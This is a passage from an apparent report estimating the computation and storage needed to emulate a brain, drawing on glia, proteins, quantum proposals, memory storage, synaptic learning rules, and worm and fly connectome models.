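Electric fields are a weaker candidate. In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues found that a slow wave of activity could cross between two separated pieces of hippocampal tissue with no synapses or gap junctions connecting them. When the experimenters canceled the electric field, the wave no longer crossed. An earlier study found that fields could influence the timing of spikes even though they changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt. In a living brain, hundreds of other inputs might swamp such a small change. When Carlsmith reviewed the evidence, nobody had shown that a healthy brain uses the effect.

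If fields matter, a model can probably represent them coarsely, because each one combines the activity of many cells. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that updating a grid of 10-micrometer cubes would take about as much processing as a compartment model of every neuron and glial cell. That estimate looks too high, because there would be about 10^12 cubes and 10^15 compartments. If each cube took as much work as a compartment, the field would need about a thousandth as much computation as the compartment model.

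### Glia that make a fish give up

Larval zebrafish swim to hold their position when the scene below them drifts. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues used this behavior to study how the fish respond when swimming doesn't work. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, a follow-up to that work, describes the apparatus. The fish's body is fixed in gel with its tail free, and a projector shows moving stripes on the floor. Normally a computer tracks the tail and shifts the stripes as if each stroke had carried the fish forward. Then the computer stops responding to the tail, so swimming no longer affects the stripes.

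After tens of seconds of this, the fish stopped trying. Mu and colleagues found that when swimming failed, certain neurons released norepinephrine, a modulator related to adrenaline. These neurons activated radial astroglia, which resemble the astrocytes of mammals. Calcium built up in the glia with each failed attempt, and the glia then suppressed swimming. The glia are therefore part of how the fish decides to stop, and a model with only neurons would have to produce the same effect some other way.

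The effect is slow, though, and one variable may be enough to describe it. Suppose each failed stroke adds 1 to a counter that leaks away with a time constant of 20 seconds, and the fish gives up when the counter reaches 15. At one stroke a second, the counter after t seconds is about

$$20\,(1 - e^{-t/20})$$

which reaches 15 after 28 seconds. Giving each of the human brain's 84 billion or so non-neuronal cells a counter like this, with ten updates a second and ten operations per update, would take about 10^13 FLOP/s.

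Fly larvae have a similar circuit. According to *More Than Mortar*, a review, their astrocytes respond to octopamine, an insect counterpart of norepinephrine, by releasing a substance that quiets nearby dopamine neurons. The larvae need this pathway to follow smells and to startle normally. In zebrafish, the same norepinephrine neurons take part in the response to low oxygen. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) reports that destroying these neurons greatly reduced the glia's response across the brain, and that activating them for a minute changed swimming and breathing much as low oxygen did.

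Human astrocytes may require more than one variable each. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each one contacts about two million synapses. In rodents, some astrocyte branches respond within about 120 milliseconds of nearby neural activity, and some can detect a single synaptic event. If a model needed a separate glial variable at every synapse, the 10^14 to 10^15 variables would take 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which reaches the top of Carlsmith's range. He doubts that glia do so much, mainly because a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. Anthony Zador told him that glia are very important for understanding disease but not for the brain's computing.

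The zebrafish work is a reason to be cautious about such judgments. According to *Insights Into Central Nervous System Glial Cell Formation and Function From Zebrafish*, it was unclear until recently whether zebrafish had astrocyte-like cells with such complex shapes, or whether these cells contributed to neural circuits. Researchers learned what the glia did by imaging the whole brain while the fish behaved, which nobody can do in a human.

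### Genes and protein states

Michael Greenberg and Edward Ziff found in 1984 that a signal from outside a mammalian cell could switch on a gene called Fos within minutes. The same happens in neurons, and changes in gene activity help some changes at synapses last. A model can probably hold gene activity constant when simulating a one-minute conversation, but it can't when simulating a decade.

Because genes act slowly, following them takes surprisingly little arithmetic. With 20,000 genes in each of 10^11 neurons, one update a minute and ten operations per update, the total is

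$$\frac{10^{11} \times 20{,}000 \times 10}{60\ \text{seconds}} \approx 3 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Storing one byte for each gene in every cell would take 2,000 terabytes, about as much as 10^15 synaptic weights at 16 bits each. Getting the data would be much harder than storing it, because researchers would have to measure gene activity in each cell and work out how each gene responds to the others.

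Proteins are harder to simplify. A cell can switch many of them on or off by attaching a phosphate group, and a protein with ten such sites has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. Many of these reactions take seconds, but whether a synapse strengthens can depend on timing differences of a few milliseconds. Upinder Bhalla, who models this chemistry, has suggested that a neuron performs about a million chemical "computations per second". For 10^11 neurons that comes to 10^17 operations per second, if one operation is enough to simulate each computation. Of these processes, changes in protein states therefore seem the most likely to raise an estimate, particularly if they store memories that can't be read from the strengths of the synapses.

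### Thagard's count of proteins

Thagard argued that forecasters who count only neurons and synapses, such as Moravec and Kurzweil, could be badly wrong about the brain's computing power. He noted that a typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, and that chemical reactions can, according to one mathematical result, in principle carry out the operations of any computer. Hormones and other modulators also let cells affect neurons they have no synapse with, over hours as well as milliseconds. Chemistry shapes emotion, and emotion shapes decisions. Patients with damage to the links between the brain's emotional and cognitive areas often make bad decisions even though their verbal and mathematical abilities are intact.

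Sandberg and Bostrom list Thagard's estimate as 10^23 operations per second, while Carlsmith lists it as 10^21. The original paper gives 10^23, but that figure depends on an arithmetic error. Thagard multiplies "a billion times 100 billion" and gets 10^17, when the product is 10^20. He then supposes that a hormone-releasing neuron might influence a million others, and multiplies 10^17 by a million to get 10^23. With the correct product, the same steps give 10^26.

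Neither number deserves much weight. Thagard says he doesn't know how many neurons one hormone-releasing cell affects, and multiplying that number by the number of proteins makes little sense, because a single protein doesn't release hormones. The calculation also leaves out a rate, which amounts to assuming that each protein acts once a second. A liver cell has about as many proteins as a neuron, and a human liver has on the order of 10^11 cells, so by this method the liver would have roughly as many processors as the brain.

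Energy is another problem. The brain makes about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, which would be only two for each of its 10^20 proteins even if spikes used none. Attaching a phosphate group usually uses one ATP, so the average protein could switch this way at most about twice a second. Proteins can also change state by binding and releasing other molecules, which need not use ATP, so the ATP supply doesn't limit all of their activity. But 10^23 operations per second also exceeds the limit of about 7 × 10^21 that Landauer's principle sets if each operation erases a bit.

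Thagard's qualitative argument is better than his arithmetic, and it is largely compatible with the model that needs less computation. Most of his evidence about emotion concerns drugs, hormones and overall levels of transmitters. Caffeine changes how people think even though it spreads through the whole brain rather than going to particular synapses. This suggests that a few overall concentrations account for much of chemistry's influence, though it doesn't rule out finer effects. Thagard compared models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes, and he didn't conclude that models of the mind must be molecular.

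### Simulating one neuron molecule by molecule

Someone unsure which chemistry matters might want to simulate all of it. Molecular dynamics programs do this for small systems by calculating the forces on every atom, moving each atom a tiny distance and repeating. Each step has to be about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) long to follow the atoms' vibrations.

Using the roadmap's figures, one neuron's share of the brain is about 10^14 molecules, at 1,000 operations per molecule per step. One second of its life would take

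$$10^{14} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{15} = 10^{32}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The supercomputer LineShine would need about 1.4 million years to simulate one second of the neuron's activity, and more than 1,400 years for a single one-millisecond spike. Adding processors would help only up to a point, because each step depends on the one before. If a machine with unlimited processors could finish each step in a microsecond, simulating one second would still take 32 years.

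Such a simulation would also need a starting position for every molecule, which no scan provides. Molecular dynamics is more useful for studying one part at a time. A simulation of a single ion channel can help explain how quickly charged atoms pass through it, and a compartment model can then use that rate as a single number.

Programs that track molecules' concentrations or reactions can take much longer time steps because they ignore the vibrations. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated in a 2018 talk that a real-time molecular simulation of the whole brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is 25 trillion times less than the roadmap's 10^43, but still far beyond any existing machine.

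### Quantum proposals

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding includes something no ordinary computer can reproduce, and that the explanation must lie in quantum physics. The anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the relevant quantum effects might occur in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In their joint theory, a microtubule's proteins can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, and these superpositions play a part in consciousness.

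The main physical objection is that the brain is warm and wet, and contact with surrounding molecules destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that decoherence would take between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds in neurons and microtubules. Even the longest of these times is ten billion times shorter than a spike. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modeled a different superposition from the one in their theory. Their own calculation gave 10 to 100 microseconds, and they proposed ways the cell might protect the states for longer.

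In 2024 Michael Wiest's group reported that rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anesthetic gas. Supporters of the quantum hypothesis had predicted such a delay, but it could also occur if microtubules affected anesthesia through ordinary chemistry. In a 2008 review, Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond the quantum chemistry that holds all molecules together.

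If the proposals were right, no set of summary variables small enough to compute would be sufficient. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain has about 10^16 microtubules, or roughly 100,000 per neuron. If each held one quantum bit and those within a neuron formed a single quantum system, an ordinary computer would in general need 2^100,000 numbers to describe one neuron's state. An emulation would then require a quantum computer, and estimates in FLOP/s would be meaningless.

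## Keeping the individual: memory, learning and stored state

A model of a typical human brain can generate most of its wiring from rules, as Izhikevich's brain-scale program did at every time step. But no rule can reproduce the connections a particular person has built up over a lifetime. A model that must keep that person's memories and skills, as Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for an individual emulation requires, needs a record of that person's brain. What the record must contain depends on where the brain stores long-term memories.

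### Connections and their strengths

The usual view is that long-term memory is stored in which neurons connect and how strongly. *What is memory?* traces the idea to Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that neurons active at the same time strengthen their connections and so form an assembly. Activity in part of the assembly can later activate the rest.

Researchers call the physical trace of a memory an engram, and since 2012 they have been able to activate engrams in mice. They alter the animal so that neurons active during an experience start making a light-sensitive channel. They can later reactivate those neurons by shining light into the brain. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists the founding experiments. Liu and colleagues labeled neurons in part of the hippocampus while mice learned to fear a place, and found that reactivating those neurons later was enough to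 trigger recall. Ramirez and colleagues used the method to give mice a false memory.

Activating labeled neurons can even bring back memories the animal has lost, so a brain can evidently store things that no longer show in behavior. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers labeled neurons in 17-day-old mice that were getting foot shocks. Mice normally forget what happens to them at that age, but when light activated the labeled neurons at 63 days, the mice froze in fear, while mice that had never been shocked did not.

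Other experiments have changed synapses directly instead of picking out cells. *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* describes how Nabavi and colleagues implanted a fear memory in 2014 by pairing a shock with light stimulation of the nerve fibers that carry sound to the amygdala. Slow stimulation, which weakens synapses, switched the memory off, and fast stimulation, which strengthens them, switched it back on. In a later experiment, *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, researchers primed a set of synapses in mice, trained the mice to fear a tone, and weakened the primed synapses a day later. For up to two weeks the mice froze much less at the tone, though they still feared the place where the shocks had happened. The same weakening did not affect recall in trained mice without the priming, so the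 disruption depended on the priming. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* reviews work in which Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to wipe out the synapses that had grown stronger as mice learned to balance on a turning rod. The mice lost that skill but kept another one they had learned earlier.

A result from Ryan and colleagues fits less neatly. After training mice, they gave them a drug that blocked the making of new proteins and, as a result, the usual strengthening of synapses. The mice seemed to have forgotten, but activating the labeled cells with light brought the memory back. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, this suggests that recall does not depend on stronger synapses as long as something activates the right cells. Perhaps the pattern of connections holds the memory, and the strengths let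 ordinary cues reach it. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* goes further and casts doubt on whether the strengthening matters for retrieval at all, since a second dose of such a drug just before the test can also bring the memory back.

A modeler who copies both the connections and their strengths doesn't have to settle this argument, but copying only the strengths would be risky. In *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe evidence that young mice form a fear memory by strengthening synapses in one part of the hippocampus, while old mice form an equally good memory by adding inputs to dendritic spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses sit.

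### Memories inside the cell

The psychologist Randy Gallistel rejects the synaptic view. He argues that an animal that has learned a distance or a waiting time must store it as a number and use it later in a calculation. He thinks a synapse's strength is a poor place to keep a number because it mixes together too many features of past experience. He suggests that a molecule inside the neuron, perhaps RNA, holds it instead. The main difficulty is that nobody has found how a molecule would encode the number, or any machinery that could write it and read it back fast enough to guide behavior.

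David Glanzman's laboratory ran a more direct experiment on the sea slug *Aplysia*. After repeated shocks, the slug withdraws its siphon for longer when touched, a change called sensitization. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018), Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues injected RNA from the nervous systems of trained slugs into untrained ones, which became sensitized too. The effect required DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that alters gene activity. In a dish, the RNA made sensory neurons more excitable, but not motor neurons.

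Sensitization is one of the simplest kinds of learning, which limits what the result can show. A signal that made sensory neurons more excitable would be enough to produce it, without containing any information about a particular event. Nobody has transferred the memory of a route through a maze from one animal to another this way. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, say that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive proof is still missing.

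If the RNA only sets how excitable a neuron is, a model needs one more number per neuron. If Gallistel is right, the model needs more, but even a kilobyte for each of 86 billion neurons is only 86 terabytes. The data would be hard to get, because a scan of the brain's shapes and connections would not include the molecules, and nobody could decode them.

Molecules also matter to the synaptic view, because a synapse's proteins wear out within hours or weeks, but some memories last a lifetime. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* proposes that persistent kinases, enzymes that stay active long after the event that switched them on, maintain a strengthened synapse while the cell replaces its parts. The review calls this hypothesis unproven. In 2024, Panayiotis Tsokas and colleagues reported that one such kinase, PKMζ, binds to an anchoring protein called KIBRA, and that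 drugs separating the two disrupt month-old memories in mice. A simulation may not need to model this process, since a number in a computer's memory stays the same until something changes it. It would need to include the proteins, or a summary of them, if they also affect how easily a synapse changes later.

### What neuroscientists believe

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of them specialists in engrams or related work and 279 from the author lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Of these, 70.5 percent agreed or strongly agreed that the brain holds long-term memories mainly in lasting changes to which neurons connect and how strongly, and not in finer details of molecules or parts of cells.

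Respondents agreed much less about how finely someone would have to examine a brain to read a memory from it. Most would ignore atomic detail, but a majority thought it necessary to identify and locate at least some individual biomolecules. These views may be compatible, since the number of receptors at a synapse helps set its strength.

The survey also asked people to imagine an animal's brain preserved chemically, under ideal conditions, with its fine structure intact.

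| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Emulating the animal's long-term memory behavior, from its brain structure and recordings of other members of its species | 40% |
| The same, with recordings from the animal's own brain cells as well | 62% |

The 41 percent figure poorly represents individual opinions, because the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Respondents also gave a full emulation almost the same chance as decoding a few memories, which is odd because decoding should be far easier. They may have been expressing a general attitude to the whole idea. The rise to 62 percent is more informative, because it suggests that many of them doubt structure alone can reveal how one animal's cells behave.

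Engram specialists gave a median of 30 percent for decoding, against 50 percent for the others, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance. Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the conference group responded. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and biostasis means preserving people in the hope of reviving them. Some respondents who agreed with the synaptic statement added comments such as "wild speculation".

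### Restarting a silent brain

Some operations on the aorta require surgeons to stop the patient's circulation. They first cool the body, often to below 20 °C, so that the brain can survive without blood flow. The brain's electrical activity fades as it cools. *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Stecker, Cheung and colleagues, 2001) reports that in 109 patients, the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp, went flat at 17.8 °C on average.

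Patients whose circulation is stopped during surgery wake up as themselves. For *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues sent questionnaires to people with mentally demanding jobs whose circulation had been stopped for 17 to 54 minutes, with only cooling to protect the brain. A score of 3 meant "not much change" since before the operation. The 29 patients who replied averaged 3.01, and their relatives, asked separately, gave them an average of 3.00.

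If long-term memory depended on neurons continuing to fire, these patients should have lost it. An emulation therefore probably doesn't need to capture the voltage of every neuron at one instant. It could start with no neural activity and let it build up again, as a patient's brain does, losing only what the person had in mind at the time.

Cooling doesn't always silence the brain's electrical activity completely. Only 60 percent of Stecker's patients had a flat EEG by the time they reached 18 °C or had been cooling for 30 minutes. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, got nine usable recordings from forehead sensors, and three of them had slow waves while the circulation was off. Even a flat EEG can't rule out scattered spikes, because the electrodes pick up only the combined activity of many cells.

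Recovery is not always complete. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, found a cognitive deficit in about 40 percent of patients four weeks after surgery. They counted a clear drop in any of five areas of testing as a deficit, which is a lenient criterion, and the American College of Cardiology's *Cognitive Effects During Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* (2023) reports average changes close to zero for the trial those patients came from. The trial is also a weak test of the effects of electrical silence in the brain, because surgeons kept blood flowing to the brain and cooled some patients only to between 24 and 28 °C. But a questionnaire like Percy's could easily miss small losses.

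Circulatory arrest also can't settle whether memories are stored in synapses or molecules, because both survive it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention a finding that complicates the synaptic view: the dendritic spines of mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and return in the same places on rewarming. Something other than the visible spine must record where each spine was, and a scan of a cold brain might miss synapses that would have returned an hour later.

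### How many bits per synapse

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a clever way to estimate how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have had the same history of spikes on either side, so if experience sets their strength they should match. A synapse's size is a good guide to its strength, and in 17 such pairs from rat hippocampus the sizes typically varied by only about 8 percent within a pair. Across the tissue, sizes varied 60-fold. Bartol and colleagues concluded that there is room for at least 26 distinguishable sizes, each roughly 17 percent larger than the one below:

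$$1.17^{26} \approx 60, \qquad \log_2 26 \approx 4.7\ \text{bits}$$

A stricter threshold for telling sizes apart gave 4.5 bits. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues applied information theory to the same part of the hippocampus and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Other regions may store less, since Cailey Bromer and colleagues found about 2.7 bits in the nearby dentate gyrus in 2018. All these figures come from small pieces of rat brain.

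At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of 10^15 synapses would fill about 590 terabytes. The record also has to include which neurons each synapse joins. If the program groups synapses by receiving neuron, it only has to store the sender for each one, but identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, about eight times as many as the strength. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows 20 bits for a sender among a million nearby neurons, 10 to 13 for the synapse's position on the receiving cell, and 16 for the state of the synapse's two sides.

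| Recorded for each synapse | Bits | 10^14 synapses, terabytes | 10^15 synapses, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength only | 4.7 | 59 | 590 |
| Strength and sender, out of all neurons | 42 | 520 | 5,200 |
| State, nearby sender and position | About 50 | 600 | 6,000 |

Efficient coding can reduce the storage needed for the wiring. An axon can connect only to dendrites within its reach, so each connection is a choice among few candidates. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* uses a figure of 5 to 10 bits per synapse for wiring and strength together. But a program can use this coding only if it also stores the path of every axon and dendrite.

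### Rules for learning

The record describes the person on the day of the scan. To go on learning, the model needs a rule for changing its synapses. The most widely used is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. An input that arrives shortly before the neuron spikes may have helped cause the spike, so the synapse gets stronger. An input that arrives just afterward can't have helped, and the synapse gets weaker. *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity* (2022) gives a version by Song and colleagues. If Δt is the time from the input to the neuron's own spike, the weight changes by

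$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t \le 0 \end{cases}$$

With A₊ at 1 percent and τ₊ at 20 milliseconds, an input 10 milliseconds before the spike strengthens the synapse by 0.6 percent.

Programs avoid comparing every pair of spikes by keeping a trace for each neuron, a number that jumps to 1 when the neuron spikes and then fades. In the form that *FSpiNN* (2020) uses, with its exponent set to 1, the updates are

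$$\text{input arrives:}\quad w \leftarrow w - \eta_{pre}\, x_{post}\, w$$

$$\text{neuron spikes:}\quad w \leftarrow w + \eta_{post}\, x_{pre}\,(w_{max} - w)$$

where x_pre and x_post are the traces of the sending and receiving neurons, and each η sets how fast the synapse learns. The updates take three and four operations. If senders and receivers both fire once a second, learning adds seven FLOP per synaptic event, well within the 100 that Carlsmith allowed for it.

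The data traffic is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Without learning, the program looks up a neuron's input synapses only when spikes reach them, but with this rule it must also look up all of them, perhaps 10,000, whenever the neuron itself spikes. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) reports that delivering spikes takes most of the running time even without plasticity, and that learning rules, when present, can account for a considerable part of the delivery time.

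Simple timing rules also get some things wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues note that they miss the effects of bursts and of how often a neuron fires. Calcium-based rules, such as one by Shouval and colleagues from 2002, do better by following the calcium concentration c at each synapse:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta(c)\,(\Omega(c) - w)$$

Ω(c) is the strength toward which the synapse moves. A moderate amount of calcium lowers it, and a large amount raises it. Much of the calcium enters through NMDA receptors, which need both an incoming signal and a raised voltage to open, so the order of the spikes still matters.

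This can take far more computation, because calcium keeps changing between spikes. The table assumes 10^15 synapses, neurons that fire once a second, 50 operations for a calcium update at each spike and 10 for an update at each millisecond. The two operation counts are guesses.

| Learning rule | FLOP/s for all synapses |
|---|---|
| None, one addition per input | 10^15 |
| Spike timing | 8 × 10^15 |
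| Calcium, updated when either neuron spikes | 10^17 |
| Calcium, updated every millisecond | 10^19 |

A program can wait until the next spike to calculate the calcium level if calcium fades along a known curve between spikes. This is harder if activity elsewhere on the dendrite keeps changing the local voltage.

### A minute, a day and a year

Both compute scenarios in the 2025 report leave out long-term plasticity, so their figures are for a brain whose synapses undergo no lasting change. Over a minute, this might barely affect behavior, since the model could hold the last few sentences of a conversation in its ongoing activity. The short-term synaptic changes in the more complex scenario would help it do this.

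By evening, a fully frozen model could still discuss its childhood but would not remember eating lunch. The nearest human case is Henry Molaison, who lost most of both hippocampi to surgery in 1953 and could afterward hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. He still got better with practice at drawing while looking in a mirror, though he didn't remember practicing. A fully frozen model could not improve in this way. After a year it would have learned no new faces and would still expect its friends to be as they were on the day of the scan. Written notes could help it with facts, as they do for patients with amnesia, but would not give it new skills or habits.

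Switching learning on can damage the memories the model started with if the learning rule is wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that basic Hebbian rules make synapses grow out of control unless modelers add a stabilizing mechanism. Even a slightly wrong rule would do more damage the longer the model ran. A scan can't supply the correct rule because it records how strong the synapses are, not how they would change.

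## Testing the choice on animals with mapped brains

Nobody can check a complete model of a human brain against the original, because no wiring map exists and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells. Models of small animals' brains are easier to check, because researchers have mapped every neuron in a few of these animals, can record much of the brain's activity, and can switch chosen neurons on and off. They can therefore build a model at a chosen level of detail and score its predictions. The scores are hard to compare, though, because some models have one fitted parameter and others have hundreds or millions.

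### Forty years of worm models

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of work. No model yet behaves like the worm across many situations.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the 1986 map as a composite of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. It has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles, but it doesn't show each synapse's strength or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). Modelers have to guess the signs from other evidence. If each guess has a 90 percent chance of being right, a chain of three synapses has the right overall sign only 76 percent of the time.

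Most of the worm's neurons probably don't spike, either. They signal with graded voltages, which depend on each cell's ion channels, so a point neuron that fires at a threshold is a poor model of them. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can represent the neurons at several levels of detail, up to compartment models with Hodgkin-Huxley channels. But researchers have measured only a few of the worm's channels directly, so the project had to use values from other species. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive a simulated body, but the body sends no signals back. The model can crawl, but finding food by smell, seeking a comfortable temperature and learning are still goals.

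BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, does send signals back. It models 136 of the neurons as branching cells with ion channels, and the team fitted the network to recordings of how the activity of real neurons rises and falls together. The simulated worm senses an attractive substance and zigzags toward it, as real worms do. The team also altered the network's structure to see how its activity and movement changed, and this kind of experiment can show which details matter. But approaching a target is only one behavior. Real worms also reverse, sleep, lay eggs and learn to avoid harmful food.

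Progress was slow mainly because the data came late. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and a crawling worm bends so much that it is hard for software to track which neuron is which. One of the best data sets, from 2023, covers about 60 freely moving worms and 1,000 minutes in total, but includes only about 150 neurons in the head, sampled 1.7 times a second. Some signals also bypass the wiring, as the experiments with neuropeptides showed.

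In 2024, Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict neural activity without using the worm's wiring. They trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. The networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Because the networks had no body or senses, they don't show how the worm produces behavior, but a model based on the wiring should be able to predict activity at least as well.

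### A fly brain with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain as identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. The wiring came from FlyWire, a map of one female fly's brain. They used each neuron's transmitter, which software had predicted from electron microscope images, to determine whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

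Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g that fades after each spike it receives:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - v_{rest})}{20\ \text{ms}}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{5\ \text{ms}}$$

When a neuron spikes, the program raises g in each receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two, or lowers it by that amount if the sender is inhibitory. A neuron spikes when v reaches 7 millivolts above rest. With these values, a single spike can make the receiving neuron spike only if about 160 synapses connect the two, but about 50 are enough if the sender fires 100 times a second.

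The 0.275 was the only value the researchers fitted. Mineault (2026) says in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they found it by trial and error. Everything else came from the map or from earlier studies of flies. The model has no dendrites, gap junctions, neuromodulation or learning.

Shiu and colleagues first tested their model on feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the first segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire every time. After they shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

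They then activated 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but always predicting "no extension" would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87 percent. Ten of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, which is a stronger result because only 14 types had any effect.

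The model predicted that a group of taste neurons labeled Ir94e would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Both predictions were right, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. The model also did well on a separate circuit, in which touch neurons on the antennae make the fly groom them. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and imaging confirmed this, whereas counting direct synapses would probably have given the wrong answer.

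Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent agreed with experiment. Excluding the screen of 106 types, 84 percent did.

The model's failures show what it is missing. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by silencing another neuron that was holding the response back. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so there is nothing for Phantom to silence. A neuron called Usnea is important for feeding in real flies, but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the whole neuron were off. Giving neurons a background firing rate would require very little computation, so the first failure isn't evidence that a simulation needs finer detail. The second might be, although a slow variable for each peptide could be enough.

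### Training the wiring to see motion

Shiu and colleagues' model predicts which neurons take part in a response, but they did not expect its firing rates to be accurate. Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, aimed for more detailed predictions in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. Each neuron is a point with a graded voltage, and the wiring map determines which neurons connect and through how many synapses.

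Lappalainen and colleagues didn't know how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong its synapses are, so they found those values by training the network. They trained it to estimate how each part of the scene in a video clip was moving, using a program that adjusted the unknown values to reduce the network's errors. All cells of a type share the same values, so there were only 734 to fit. The trained network's predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, including on which cells respond to light or dark and which respond most strongly to motion in a particular direction.

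The recordings played no part in the training, so they test the model independently. The result suggests that a point neuron can be good enough when modelers know both the wiring and what the circuit is for. But that knowledge did not fully determine the solution. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network, and their solutions differed for some of the cells.

The method would be hard to extend to a whole person. A programmer can specify and score motion detection, but nobody can write down the task that a person's temporal lobe performs. Sharing values within a cell type also works well in the fly's eye because the eye repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the model uses a template built from many copies of that circuit and so doesn't describe any particular fly.

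### The simulated fly of March 2026

Eon Systems connected these two models to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats.

Eon Systems explains that the simulated brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Sugar on the legs activates taste neurons in Shiu's model, and virtual dust activates the touch neurons on the antennae. The program then reads the activity of a handful of the brain's output neurons. Two of them steer, one sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain toward the body. The team chose by hand how much each neuron's firing should change the fly's movement, and passed the result to controllers that could already make the body walk. The company calls the visual activity in the video "somewhat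 decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

The brain model chooses among a few behaviors, and other software carries them out. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that three rules would have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The NeuroMechFly team had already published a similar-looking video made without a connectome. Carboncopies adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can turn even badly timed signals into normal-looking steps.

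Srinivas Turaga, an author of the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network might make the body walk if researchers connected it this way. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Transmitter reported that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon describes connections set by hand and controllers trained to imitate walking. Either way, the walking is not evidence that the brain model is accurate.

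### Where the 91 percent comes from

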